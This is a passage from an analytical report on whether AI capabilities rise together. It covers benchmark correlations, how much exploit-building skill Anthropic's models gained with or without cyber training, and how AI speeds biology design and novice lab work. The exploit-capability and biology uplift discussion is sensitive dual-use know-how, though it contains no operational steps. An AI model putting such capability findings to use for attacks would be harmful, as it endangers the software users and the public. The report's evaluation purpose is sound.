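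Visual skill is the least closely tied to the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten or fewer models a set of picture puzzles adapted from a human intelligence test, and the scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) reported that people solved its 85 visual problems 96.1% of the time, while the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%. Claude Fable 5, a leader in coding and reasoning, solved 3.5%.

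Newer models do much better on simple images, but their errors are still concentrated there. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in November on 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of all wrong answers, most often because a model misjudged a position or direction or miscounted objects. That percentage depends on the choice of questions, since 58% included images and at least one earlier model had answered each question incorrectly. It also depends on the AI judge that assigned the causes, though a second judge arrived at 72%.

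On the candidate questions, people were most accurate on vision and least accurate on mathematics and symbol manipulation, the reverse of the models' pattern. The models' relative weakness in vision matters for any technology that depends on a model's vision, including robots.

The strictest score in the exam is the chance that a model answers all four variants correctly on four tries each, sixteen answers in all. Three models show how unevenly it can change:

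| Model | Mathematics and algorithms | Reasoning and language | Spatial tasks | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 71% | 82% | 33% | 31% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83% | 83% | 74% | 62% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98% | 89% | 90% | 90% |

Between two versions of Claude Fable, the vision score doubled while the reasoning and language score barely changed. The reasoning and language score is based on only 18 families, so noise could hide a small real gain. Even so, one developer improved the two skills at very different rates, which would be odd if a single ability controlled both.

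### Old and new models in one sample

Most of these correlations pool models of different ages, and that alone can produce a strong general factor. In a hypothetical example, three models from 2023 score 10, 20 and 30 in mathematics and 30, 20 and 10 in coding. Three models from 2026 score 70, 80 and 90 in mathematics and 90, 80 and 70 in coding. Within each year the correlation is −1, because the model that is best at one subject is worst at the other. Across all six models it is 0.86, mostly because scores in both subjects rose between 2023 and 2026.

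Epoch AI gives the example of a benchmark with results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank Claude Opus 4.5 higher. Patent data has the same problem, because fields that respond to the same boom appear to influence each other.

Across eight older benchmarks in Krakauer's data, all 28 pairwise correlations were between 0.42 and 0.96. But the correlation between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, was just 0.04. Krakauer suggests that the two skills are nearly independent. A simpler explanation is that only fairly recent models had been tested on MMLU-Pro, and their HumanEval scores tend to cluster near the top, which may leave too little variation to show a correlation. The figure is also weak evidence because it comes from very few models.

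A researcher can reduce the problem by subtracting the score expected from a model's release date and analysing what remains. When Krakauer did this for 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu measured the first factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common, and it fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the margin of error on the drop includes zero. With one entry per model instead of several for different settings, the drop was 24 points. A general factor remains in each case, but a good part of its apparent strength comes from differences in release date.

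Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in an earlier leaderboard seemed to largely reflect model size. Adjusting for size or release date can also remove too much, because newer and larger models are more capable. If a shared ability improves every year, subtracting the yearly trend also subtracts some of that ability.

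The factor may also have weakened over time. Krakauer grouped models by release date and found that the first component captured 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among those from April to September 2024. The proposed reason is that laboratories had all been training ever larger models on more data, then began to specialise in step-by-step reasoning, tool use or code. This is plausible, but each group contained only seven models. The share was 64% among four later models, but they were tested on a shorter set of benchmarks and were too few for any statistical check. Zhu found 79.4% for mid-2026, which does not suggest that the decline continued, although the benchmarks were different.

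Krakauer goes further and argues that skills trade off against one another once the general factor is removed, because the remaining correlations are mostly negative. But the arithmetic makes negative correlations nearly inevitable. The factor here is close to a model's average score, and what is left after subtracting an average from five scores must add up to about zero, so if one remainder is positive, others have to be negative. For five tests with equal spread, the average correlation between remainders is −0.25 even if no skill interferes with another, and Krakauer's average was −0.24.

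### Transfer between skills, or effort on all of them

Comparing only models of the same age would still leave the developer's wealth as a common cause. A rich laboratory can buy more computing power and better coding exercises and mathematics problems, and its models will then lead in both coding and mathematics even if practice in one never helps the other. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, every skill needs its own work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things.

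AI systems have included both narrow specialists and generalists. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict text from the web and overtook specialised systems on many language tasks. Epoch AI counts the Claude profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, since a heavy investment in agentic coding did not make those models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' spending on specialised training data is also evidence for the contingent world, but it doesn't show how much each purchase helps other skills. Mythos Preview is evidence against it, since the model became skilled with exploits without explicit training for them.

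Whether pacing can work inside a model depends on this difference. In a fully contingent world, a developer could leave out the training for a dangerous skill without weakening the model's other skills, so the coupling strength would be close to 0. In a fully deep world, it would be close to 1. A rank correlation of 0.73 could occur in either world.

Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. They should not if skills rise together only because developers train models for each of them. This is hard to test because outsiders don't know what a model saw in training. The choice of benchmark is also likely to be biased, since benchmarks that the best models fail attract the most attention.

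A controlled experiment would be more informative. Kelly and colleagues ran a small one by asking the same model to reason for longer. When they raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its strict score in mathematics and algorithms rose from 55% to 98%, but its vision score only rose from 67% to 70%. Because the experiment changed how a finished model is used, it doesn't show what happens when a developer trains the model differently.

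To find out why these skills rise together, a laboratory could make several copies of one partly trained model. One copy would get extra practice in coding, another in biology and another in reading images, while a control copy would get the same amount of ordinary text. Every copy would train with the same amount of computing power and then take all the tests, using questions that were not in any copy's training data. If each kind of practice raised all the scores, the skills would be deeply linked. If each raised only the score for its own skill, the general factor would be a result of developers working on many skills at once.

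The same design can yield a coupling strength. Suppose that a developer's models normally gain 10 index points a year in coding and 10 in biology, and that leaving out the coding practice cuts these gains to 5 and 9. Coding progress slows by 50% and biology progress by 10%, so the coupling strength from coding to biology is 0.2. The laboratory would also have to run the test in the other direction, leaving out the biology practice instead. It should give every copy a little practice on each test's format before scoring it, because a model can have a skill that it doesn't show at first. Using small models would make the tests affordable, but transfer may grow as models get larger, so the result would be convincing only if it held across several sizes.

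## Cyber tools: how much skill comes without cyber training

Cyber skill is a good test of whether a developer can leave one skill out of a model. It is so close to ordinary programming that, if any skill is tightly coupled to general ability, this one should be. A computer can also score much of it, because an exploit either gives control of a program or does not. Anthropic launched several models within a few months in 2026 and said it had not deliberately trained some of them on cyber tasks, so comparing them is roughly a controlled experiment.

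### Finding a flaw and building an exploit

An attacker has to find a flaw and then turn it into an exploit, and AI models became good at the first step before the second. Epoch AI cites the startup AISLE, which claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. This suggests that the skill was already fairly widespread, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so small models might not have found the same flaws unaided.

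Building exploits was much rarer. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 repaired flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Every model tested could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview built complete exploits for 21 of them, while no other model built any in the standard set-up. ExploitGym covers 898 flaws in a wider range of software. With two hours per flaw and the usual defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times.

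Some older tests barely show this difference. In CyberGym, a model reads a description of a known flaw and has to make the program crash, which is well short of an exploit. SoftwareReviews' *GPT-5.5-Cyber* lists CyberGym scores of 83% for Mythos Preview, 81.8% for GPT-5.5 and 73.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Epoch AI suspects that the best models are already close to the highest achievable score.

On Epoch AI's cyber index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend (with an interval of three to thirteen months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five). Much of the improvement in Mythos Preview's score came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's simulated network attacks, and a test on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money.

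A lead in cyber skill doesn't by itself show the effect of cyber training, because Mythos Preview was ahead of the general trend too. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on internal benchmarks, and concluded that the model was a one-time jump that moved the whole trend line upwards. Only the part of the cyber lead that exceeds the general lead needs a separate explanation. For example, if Mythos Preview was seven months ahead in cyber and two months ahead in general, that part would be five months. Epoch AI's interval is so wide that this comparison might not show whether cyber training contributed.

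### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Anthropic attributes the model's cyber skill to general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy. The rival explanation is that Anthropic trained the model directly on cyber tasks, using reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts many tasks, a program checks which attempts succeeded, and training strengthens whatever led to success. It works best when success is easy to check and practice material is plentiful, as in software security. Anthropic had also been testing its models' cyber skill for safety reasons, so it already had much of what this training requires.

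The main evidence for this explanation is that Mythos Preview improved enormously in cyber, substantially in software engineering and less in most other areas. A model usually improves sharply in one subject because its developer worked on that subject, as happened earlier with competition mathematics and coding. People outside Anthropic drew this inference without direct knowledge of how the company trained the model.

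The pattern is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an exploit fails if any step fails. Suppose an exploit takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the exploit about 1% of the time. If a general improvement raises its reliability to 95% per step, it will succeed about 36% of the time. A modest gain in reliability can therefore look like a sudden leap in exploit-building skill, even if the model never practiced building exploits.

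In Epoch AI's data, the early version of Mythos Preview that only matched GPT-5.5 in cyber skill was a checkpoint, a copy that Anthropic saved partway through training, so the model improved a lot between that copy and the April version. AISI found a similar improvement. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. When AISI tested the April version, it succeeded in three of ten attempts.

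Two checkpoints of one model are the same size, so the difference between them probably comes from the training in between. This is evidence against the idea that Mythos Preview became good at exploits simply because it was bigger. The extra training may not have been in cyber, though, since more practice in long programming tasks could have had the same effect.

Both explanations may be partly right. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already sometimes does successfully, so a model probably needs good engineering skills before cyber practice helps it much. The two kinds of training also overlap. Programmers spend much of their time finding and fixing bugs, so a developer can truthfully say it never trained a model to write exploits even if the model had a lot of closely related practice.

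The answer determines whether exploit-building can be separated from other skills. If the skill follows from general ability, every company that improves its programming models will eventually produce models that have it, but if it depends on targeted training, a developer can leave that training out.

If cyber skill depends on targeted training, a single careful company could more easily keep it separate from general progress, but a government might find it harder to make every company do so. A competitor with a reasonably good programming model could add cyber practice without building a larger model, and outsiders would struggle to detect it.

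### Models without deliberate cyber training

The closest thing to an experiment came in July 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states that the company "did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks", and Quartz (2026) reports that it had taken the same approach with the previous version, Claude Opus 4.8. Any improvement in cyber skill between the two should therefore come from other training. Anthropic also tested Claude Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, which provides a comparison.

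Anthropic used four main tests, all with the models' safeguards switched off:

- *OSS-Fuzz* covers about 830 entry points in 228 open-source projects. The model gets no hint about where a flaw might be. It earns a low score for causing a crash and the top score for taking control of the program.
- *ExploitBench* uses the 41 Chrome flaws. Each model made 410 attempts in all.
- *Firefox 147* starts from crashes that an earlier Claude model had already found in the Firefox browser. Each model made 250 attempts to build an exploit, without some of the browser's usual defences in the way.
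- *CyScenarioBench*, from the security company Irregular, simulates attacks with many dependent stages. Anthropic used nine of its challenges.

The last column of the table compares Opus 5's improvement with the distance between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5:

share of gap closed = (Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) ÷ (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8)

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
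| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with the top score | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox, at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| Firefox, full exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

Opus 5 improved greatly without deliberate cyber training. On Firefox it built six times as many exploits as Opus 4.8, and on ExploitBench it built 99, while Opus 4.8 built almost none. In May, Mythos Preview had been the only model to build complete exploits in ExploitBench's standard set-up. Two months later, Opus 5 did so in about a quarter of its attempts. Since this skill can arise from general training, Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview is at least plausible, but Mythos Preview may still have gained the skill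 from targeted training.

How much cyber skill a model has without cyber training also depends on its general ability. Anthropic says it also did not optimise Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller and cheaper model, for cyber. Sonnet 5 built no full exploits on ExploitBench and completed 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench challenges. A model without cyber training can therefore have almost no exploit skill or a lot of it.

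Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was clearly behind at exploiting them. The 99% figure for finding flaws is probably too high. Claude Mythos 5.1, a stronger model from September, succeeded on 78.7% of OSS-Fuzz targets. Three models that differ widely in exploit skill all scored between 78% and 80%, so the test may have a ceiling near 80%, and Mythos 5 could be better at finding flaws than its score indicates.

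The gap in full exploits may also exaggerate the difference in underlying skill, because small differences in reliability add up over many steps. On ExploitBench, Anthropic counted how many of 16 intermediate stages each model reached. When prompted to keep trying, Opus 4.8 reached an average of 5.56 stages, Opus 5 reached 10.14 and Mythos 5 reached 10.80. By that measure, Opus 5 closed 87% of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 instead of 75%.

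### Why Opus 5 fell short

General ability doesn't explain the remaining gap. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, Opus 5 scored 160.7 and Mythos 5 scored 159.5. The uncertainty on each score is several times larger than that difference. Mythos 5.1 scored only slightly higher, at 162.0, but it built 222 full exploits on ExploitBench and succeeded in 98% of its Firefox attempts. Models with almost the same general score can therefore differ by a factor of two in exploit-building.

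One possible reason for Opus 5's weaker exploit skill is its lack of cyber training. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic presented the weakness as a deliberate result of avoiding such training. This implies the company expected cyber training to make a difference, which fits poorly with the view that general ability accounts for nearly all cyber skill. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, also attributed part of the shortfall to the lack of such training.

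Another possible reason is size. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, which suggests it is smaller. A larger model may be better at keeping track of a long exploit even if it does no better on most benchmarks. The two models may also have had different amounts of programming training, and Anthropic has published too little to separate these causes. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the company did not disclose Mythos 5's size, architecture, training data or training methods. It is therefore unclear what cyber training, if any, Mythos 5 had.

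If Mythos 5 did have cyber training and the two models were otherwise alike, the table would give a direct estimate of how much that training adds. Without it, Opus 5 would have missed between a quarter and about two-thirds of the gain in full exploits, with no visible loss of general ability. Exploit-building would then be partly separable. If Mythos 5 had no cyber training, the comparison doesn't measure what such training adds, and the gap must come from size or some other part of the training.

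It's also hard to know how much cyber material Opus 5's training included. Anthropic trained it on text from the internet, which includes a lot of writing about software security, and on synthetic data from other models. If Mythos models produced some of that data, they might have passed on some of their skill. Anthropic's statement rules out deliberate practice on cyber tasks, but not these indirect routes.

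### AISI's simulated attacks

AISI got a different answer when it tested early checkpoints of Opus 5, which performed about as well as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview in simulated attacks on computer networks. One simulation, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Opus 5 completed it in eight of ten attempts, which AISI judged comparable to both Mythos models. In AISI's first evaluation, in April, Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, while Opus 4.6 got through an average of 16 steps.

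A newer simulation called Doing Life includes basic security measures, such as antivirus software on every machine. No model has completed it. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23 in its best attempt, one step further than either Mythos model, but averaged fewer steps than both. On Cooling Tower, it averaged more steps than Mythos 5 and fewer than Mythos Preview.

These simulations contain weaknesses that are common in real networks, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker can make a lot of progress by patiently combining known weaknesses, which may depend more on general ability to carry out long tasks than on skill at building new exploits. That would explain why Opus 5 did so well without cyber training. But CyScenarioBench also uses multi-stage attacks, and Opus 5 closed only 41% of the gap there.

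Neither result is precise enough to rule out the other. AISI made ten attempts on The Last Ones, and Anthropic used only nine CyScenarioBench challenges. The choice of challenges may affect the scores a lot. In June, Anthropic reported 16.6% for Opus 4.8 and 36.7% for Mythos 5, but in July it reported 24.4% and 47.0%.

AISI's simulations also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they don't show whether any of these models could attack a well-defended organisation. This matters less for comparing the models, since they all faced the same conditions.

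OpenAI's results fit the view that cyber skill rises with general ability. gentic.news reports that GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% on AISI's expert-level security challenges and its successor, GPT-5.5, scored 71.4%. The report puts Mythos Preview at 68.6%, though AISI's own April figure was 73%. According to the same report, AISI warned that cyber skills are emerging from general gains in AI. The scores alone can't establish this, because OpenAI may also have trained GPT-5.5 on cyber tasks.

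### The attempt to hold back Opus 4.7

Besides leaving cyber tasks out of training, a developer can actively try to reduce a model's cyber skill. Anthropic experimented with this while training Claude Opus 4.7, which it released in April 2026, about a week after announcing Mythos Preview. It tried to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber skill, meaning to lower it without lowering the model's other skills. Success would be direct evidence that a developer can separate the skills inside one model.

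The public scores are ambiguous. Anthropic described Opus 4.7 as notably better than Opus 4.6 at advanced software engineering, but Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% on CyberGym, while Epoch AI lists Opus 4.6 at 74%. Better programming without a higher CyberGym score is what we would expect to see if an attempt to hold back cyber skill alone had succeeded.

The smart-contract test suggests the opposite. It uses 12 contracts that were exploited in real thefts, and scores a model by how much simulated money it can take. Cheng and colleagues found that Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12. Earlier Claude models had failed on one of these contracts, and Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 were the only models in the comparison to exploit it. So if the attempt to hold back cyber skill worked at all, it didn't work on every kind.

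There is also no control, which would be a version of Opus 4.7 trained the same way but without the attempt to reduce its cyber skill. That version might have scored 80% on CyberGym, which would mean Anthropic held back a good deal, or it might have scored 73%, as Opus 4.7 did. Comparing Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 doesn't isolate the effect of the attempt, because other things changed between them too.

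Opus 5's results make a large and lasting effect less likely, because the Opus line went from 2 full exploits on ExploitBench to 99 in a single version. Whatever Anthropic learned from Opus 4.7 did not keep the exploit skill of later Opus models low.

### Models since September

General ability and cyber skill rose together in Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on September 22 and which closed the gap between the two lines. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the document. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as performing at the level of Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, on most work.

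This result would be strong evidence for a tight coupling if Anthropic had again avoided cyber training. But the summary of Opus 5.5's cyber results, unlike the one for Opus 5, doesn't mention whether it did. If Anthropic did train Opus 5.5 on cyber tasks, the result would fit the rival explanation just as well.

Anthropic has since published scores for a further model, Mythos 5.2, along with its public version, Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* includes two programming tests and two cyber tests. The programming scores in the first and last rows are those of the public versions, which are the same models with extra safeguards:

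| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | CyScenarioBench (cyber) | CVE Rediscovery (cyber) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 32.4% | 56.3% | 61.7% | 78.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 62.3% | 67.6% | 81.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 49.1% | 69.9% | 76.3% | 89.6% |

All four tests rank the models in the same order. That is also the order of release, so the table can't show whether two skills are really linked or both just improve over time.

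The sizes of the gains are more informative, but the comparison depends on which programming test is used. Between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, the CyScenarioBench score rose by 8.7 points while FrontierCode rose by only 3.6, which suggests that the Mythos line has some extra source of cyber skill. But FrontierSWE rose by 7.6 points, almost as much as the cyber score, which leaves little sign of an extra source. Anyone who wants to show that a developer has held cyber skill back would have to choose the programming test in advance, because someone who chose it afterwards could get either answer.

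Smaller models are following the larger ones. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 beat Anthropic's flagship on a test of agentic programming. It was also the first Sonnet model that Anthropic released with the cyber safeguards of its best models. Anthropic evidently thought that a model this good at programming needed them, although this precaution is not a test result.

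The skill has also spread beyond the leading American companies. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and found that it could build complete exploits on its own, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In May, Cheng and colleagues had expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available in six to twelve months.

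Both explanations of Mythos Preview predict this kind of spread. If exploit skill follows from general ability, other developers will get it as their models improve. If it comes from targeted practice, they can copy that practice with a model smaller than Mythos. So GLM-5.3 doesn't show where the skill came from, but it does show that one company can achieve only so much by leaving out cyber training. Even if Anthropic had kept exploit-building out of all its models, a downloadable model would still have had the skill by September.

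## Biology: what AI speeds up and what the laboratory still limits

Biology is a good example of AI as a research tool. AI can do much of the thinking between experiments, but the experiments still need cells, skilled people, time and *reagents*, the chemicals and enzymes that an experiment uses up. After a model designs a protein, somebody has to make it and measure what it does, which can take days or weeks, whereas a computer can check within seconds whether a software exploit written by a language model works.

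### One cycle of designing, building and testing

Biological engineers design a set of candidates, build and test them, and use the results to design the next set. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks automated most of this cycle to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes protein with the contents of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells. Its cost depends on the mixture of ingredients, and there are too many possible mixtures to try them all.

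| Step | Who or what does it | What limits its pace |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the mixtures | GPT-5, an OpenAI language model | Computation |
| Checking that the designs are possible | Software | Computation |
| Preparing and loading the ingredients | People | Hands and supplies |
| Combining the ingredients | Robots | Machine time |
| Producing the protein | Bacterial extract | A wait of about 20 hours |
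| Measuring the protein | An optical instrument | Machine time |
| Interpreting the results | GPT-5 | Computation |

The computational steps took very little time. Reshma Shetty of Ginkgo said in *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* (Scientific American) that the model could analyse the data and propose new experiments before a person had got coffee and logged in.

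The physical steps caused more trouble. In the first round, repeated measurements of the same mixture often varied by more than 40%. GPT-5 noted this, but Ginkgo's staff had to change several stock solutions before the typical variation fell to 17%. GPT-5 also suggested more than 20 additional reagents. The staff bought the ones they could find, but most of the suggested enzymes were not for sale.

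In six months the system tested 36,000 mixtures. The best one made the test protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published method. It isn't clear how much of this 40% saving came from the language model. Performance jumped in the fourth round, when Smith and colleagues gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous best method, but they also improved the DNA and the bacterial extract in that round. They compared their result with an earlier mixture, not with a conventional optimisation program running on the same robots, so a simpler program might have found similar savings.

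### The bottleneck formula

A short formula gives the most that faster computation can do for a cycle like this. Computer engineers know it as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Here f is the share of the cycle's original time that AI can shorten, and s is how many times faster AI makes that share. Suppose a scientist needs about 13 hours to interpret one plate of results and design the next, and the plate then takes 20 hours to run. The scientist's work is about 40% of the cycle, so f is 0.4. An AI model that does this work ten times faster speeds up the cycle by 1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.04), or 1.56 times. A model that does it instantly speeds up the cycle by 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67 times, because the plate still takes 20 hours.

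The formula also shows how sensitive biology is to further progress in AI. When AI is no faster than the scientist, making it 1% faster speeds up the whole cycle by 0.4%. Once AI is ten times faster, another 1% speeds up the cycle by only 0.06%. These figures are not quite coupling strengths, because s measures how fast AI works, not how fast it is improving. But they suggest that if f stays the same, biology will depend less on the pace of AI progress as AI gets faster. Eventually a slowdown in AI would barely delay biology, while faster experiments would help a lot.

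However, the formula only covers the time per cycle. AI can also reduce the number of cycles by proposing better candidates. If f is 0.4, AI works instantly, and better designs halve the number of cycles, the project finishes 3.3 times as fast, compared with 1.67 times if the number of cycles stays the same. Better designs can therefore matter more than faster design work, and the most specialised AI models in biology are built to produce better designs.

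### Biological design models

A *biological design model* is an AI model trained on DNA, RNA or protein data to predict or design biological molecules. The best-known early success was Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory could take months or years. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as experiments could. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

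AlphaFold removed a slow step from many projects by predicting protein shapes, but researchers still had to test what the proteins did. Its training data also came from laboratories, where experimenters had spent decades working out the shapes it learned from.

Other design models learn from sequences alone. To train ESM-2, a *protein language model* from 2022, researchers at Meta hid some amino acids in millions of natural proteins and had the model fill in the gaps. If the trained model gives a mutation a low probability, the mutation is more likely to damage the protein. The Arc Institute's Evo 2, from 2025, applies a similar idea to DNA. Its developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants.

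Later in 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They built and tested about 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses. The researchers could not tell which designs would work without building them. With a success rate of 50% instead of about 5%, they would have needed to build only about 30 designs to get the same number.

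### Language models as rivals and as builders

General language models have also become good at biology, so they may replace design models or help people build them. The system card for Claude Opus 5 includes two relevant tests that Anthropic ran with the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics. Both used unpublished sequences, so the model could not have seen the answers during training.

In the first test, Opus 5 received a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from an experiment that Dyno did not identify. It had to predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones with the highest possible scores. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people since 2018, most of them strong candidates for jobs that combine biology and machine learning. The people had two to three hours, and Opus 5 had two hours of computing time. On average over eight attempts, Opus 5 did better than three-quarters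 of the people at both prediction and design. Its average did not beat the best person's result, but one attempt did better than that person at predicting the scores of the highest-scoring sequences.

This test resembles building a design model. Opus 5 had almost no information about where the sequences came from, so it had to find patterns in the data and write its own program to predict the scores.

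The second test compared Opus 5 directly with a design model. It used adeno-associated virus (AAV), a harmless virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Researchers often modify the virus's outer shell, but many modified shells fail to assemble. Opus 5 had to estimate how likely each of 1,000 modified shells was to assemble. The score was the chance that a model ranks a working shell above a failed one, so guessing would score 50%.

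Opus 5 scored higher than ESM-2 with no design model and no training data for the task. In its June announcement of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic had reported that its Mythos models also beat protein language models at this task without explicit training for it. General training can therefore produce skill with proteins, as it can with exploits.

This does not show that language models have overtaken design models in general. ESM-2 was four years old, and Anthropic used it in the simplest way. It was also trained on protein sequences alone, while a general language model has probably been trained on a lot of AAV research. A recent design model trained on measurements of AAV shells would be much harder to beat. Shell assembly is also the simplest property to predict here. Doctors care more about which organs the virus reaches, which Anthropic did not test.

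The evidence that language models can build specialised models is more impressive. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 worked mostly on its own for over a week, collected data on millions of cells from 138 animal species, and trained a model to recognise cells that do the same job in distantly related animals. The trained model outperformed a recent one published in the journal *Science* and was 100 times smaller. It may be smaller partly because its purpose is narrower, but Mythos 5, a general model, did most of the work a research team would do to build it.

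Mythos 5 can also operate existing design models, so in this work language models and design models complement each other. When Anthropic gave it protein-design tools but no human help, it chose where on each target a new protein should attach, ran the tools and recovered from failures. It matched or beat skilled people, and nine of the 14 targets yielded strong candidates for drug design.

This makes it harder to slow down design models separately from general AI. A government could restrict the best design models, but a general model might build a replacement from public data. The replacement would be only as good as that data, though, and better data has to come from laboratories.

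Anthropic's protein specialists found that Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug design about tenfold. If those parts took 40% of a project's time, the whole project would go about 1.6 times as fast.

Language models are less reliable on long projects than their scores on short tests suggest. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 and an early version of Opus 5 to plan a 24-hour, $10,000 campaign and deliver 30 protein designs. The proteins had to attach to one muscle-regulating protein without attaching to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. One run of Opus 5 delivered 17 and gave up on distinguishing the two targets, and the other delivered none. Both Opus 5 runs spent too long checking their own work. Three runs are too few to establish much, and a complete set of designs may still fail in the laboratory. But the two models had scored about equally on the shorter tests, so those tests missed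 a difference that would matter to a research team.

### Two studies of novices

Language models may also let people with little training do work that used to require an expert. Two groups of researchers measured this in 2025 and published very different results in 2026.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on difficult biology problems on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a laboratory. In both studies, one group could use only the internet, while the other could also use language models.

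| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Computer | Laboratory |
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Time allowed | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 sessions of four hours |
| Measure of success | Share of answers correct | Share of people who completed three core tasks |
| Internet only | About 5% | 6.6% |
| With language models | Over 17% | 5.2% |

In the computer study, the share of correct answers was about three and a half times as high among novices who used language models as among those who did not. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds (correct answers divided by wrong ones).

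Novices with language models also beat experts on three of the four sets of problems for which the researchers had expert scores. The experts had no access to language models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage. On most sets of problems, the best language model working alone did better than the novices using such models, and many participants would have scored higher by copying a model's answer.

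The laboratory trial found no significant difference between people who had language models and people who did not. The five tasks were practice versions of steps that scientists use to produce a virus from its genetic sequence, and they involved only a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them. So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

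The more detailed results suggest that the language models helped a little. On one task, keeping human cells alive and growing, 69% of the people with language models succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. Across all the tasks, the group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that language models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes no benefit but excludes a gain as large as the one in the computer study.

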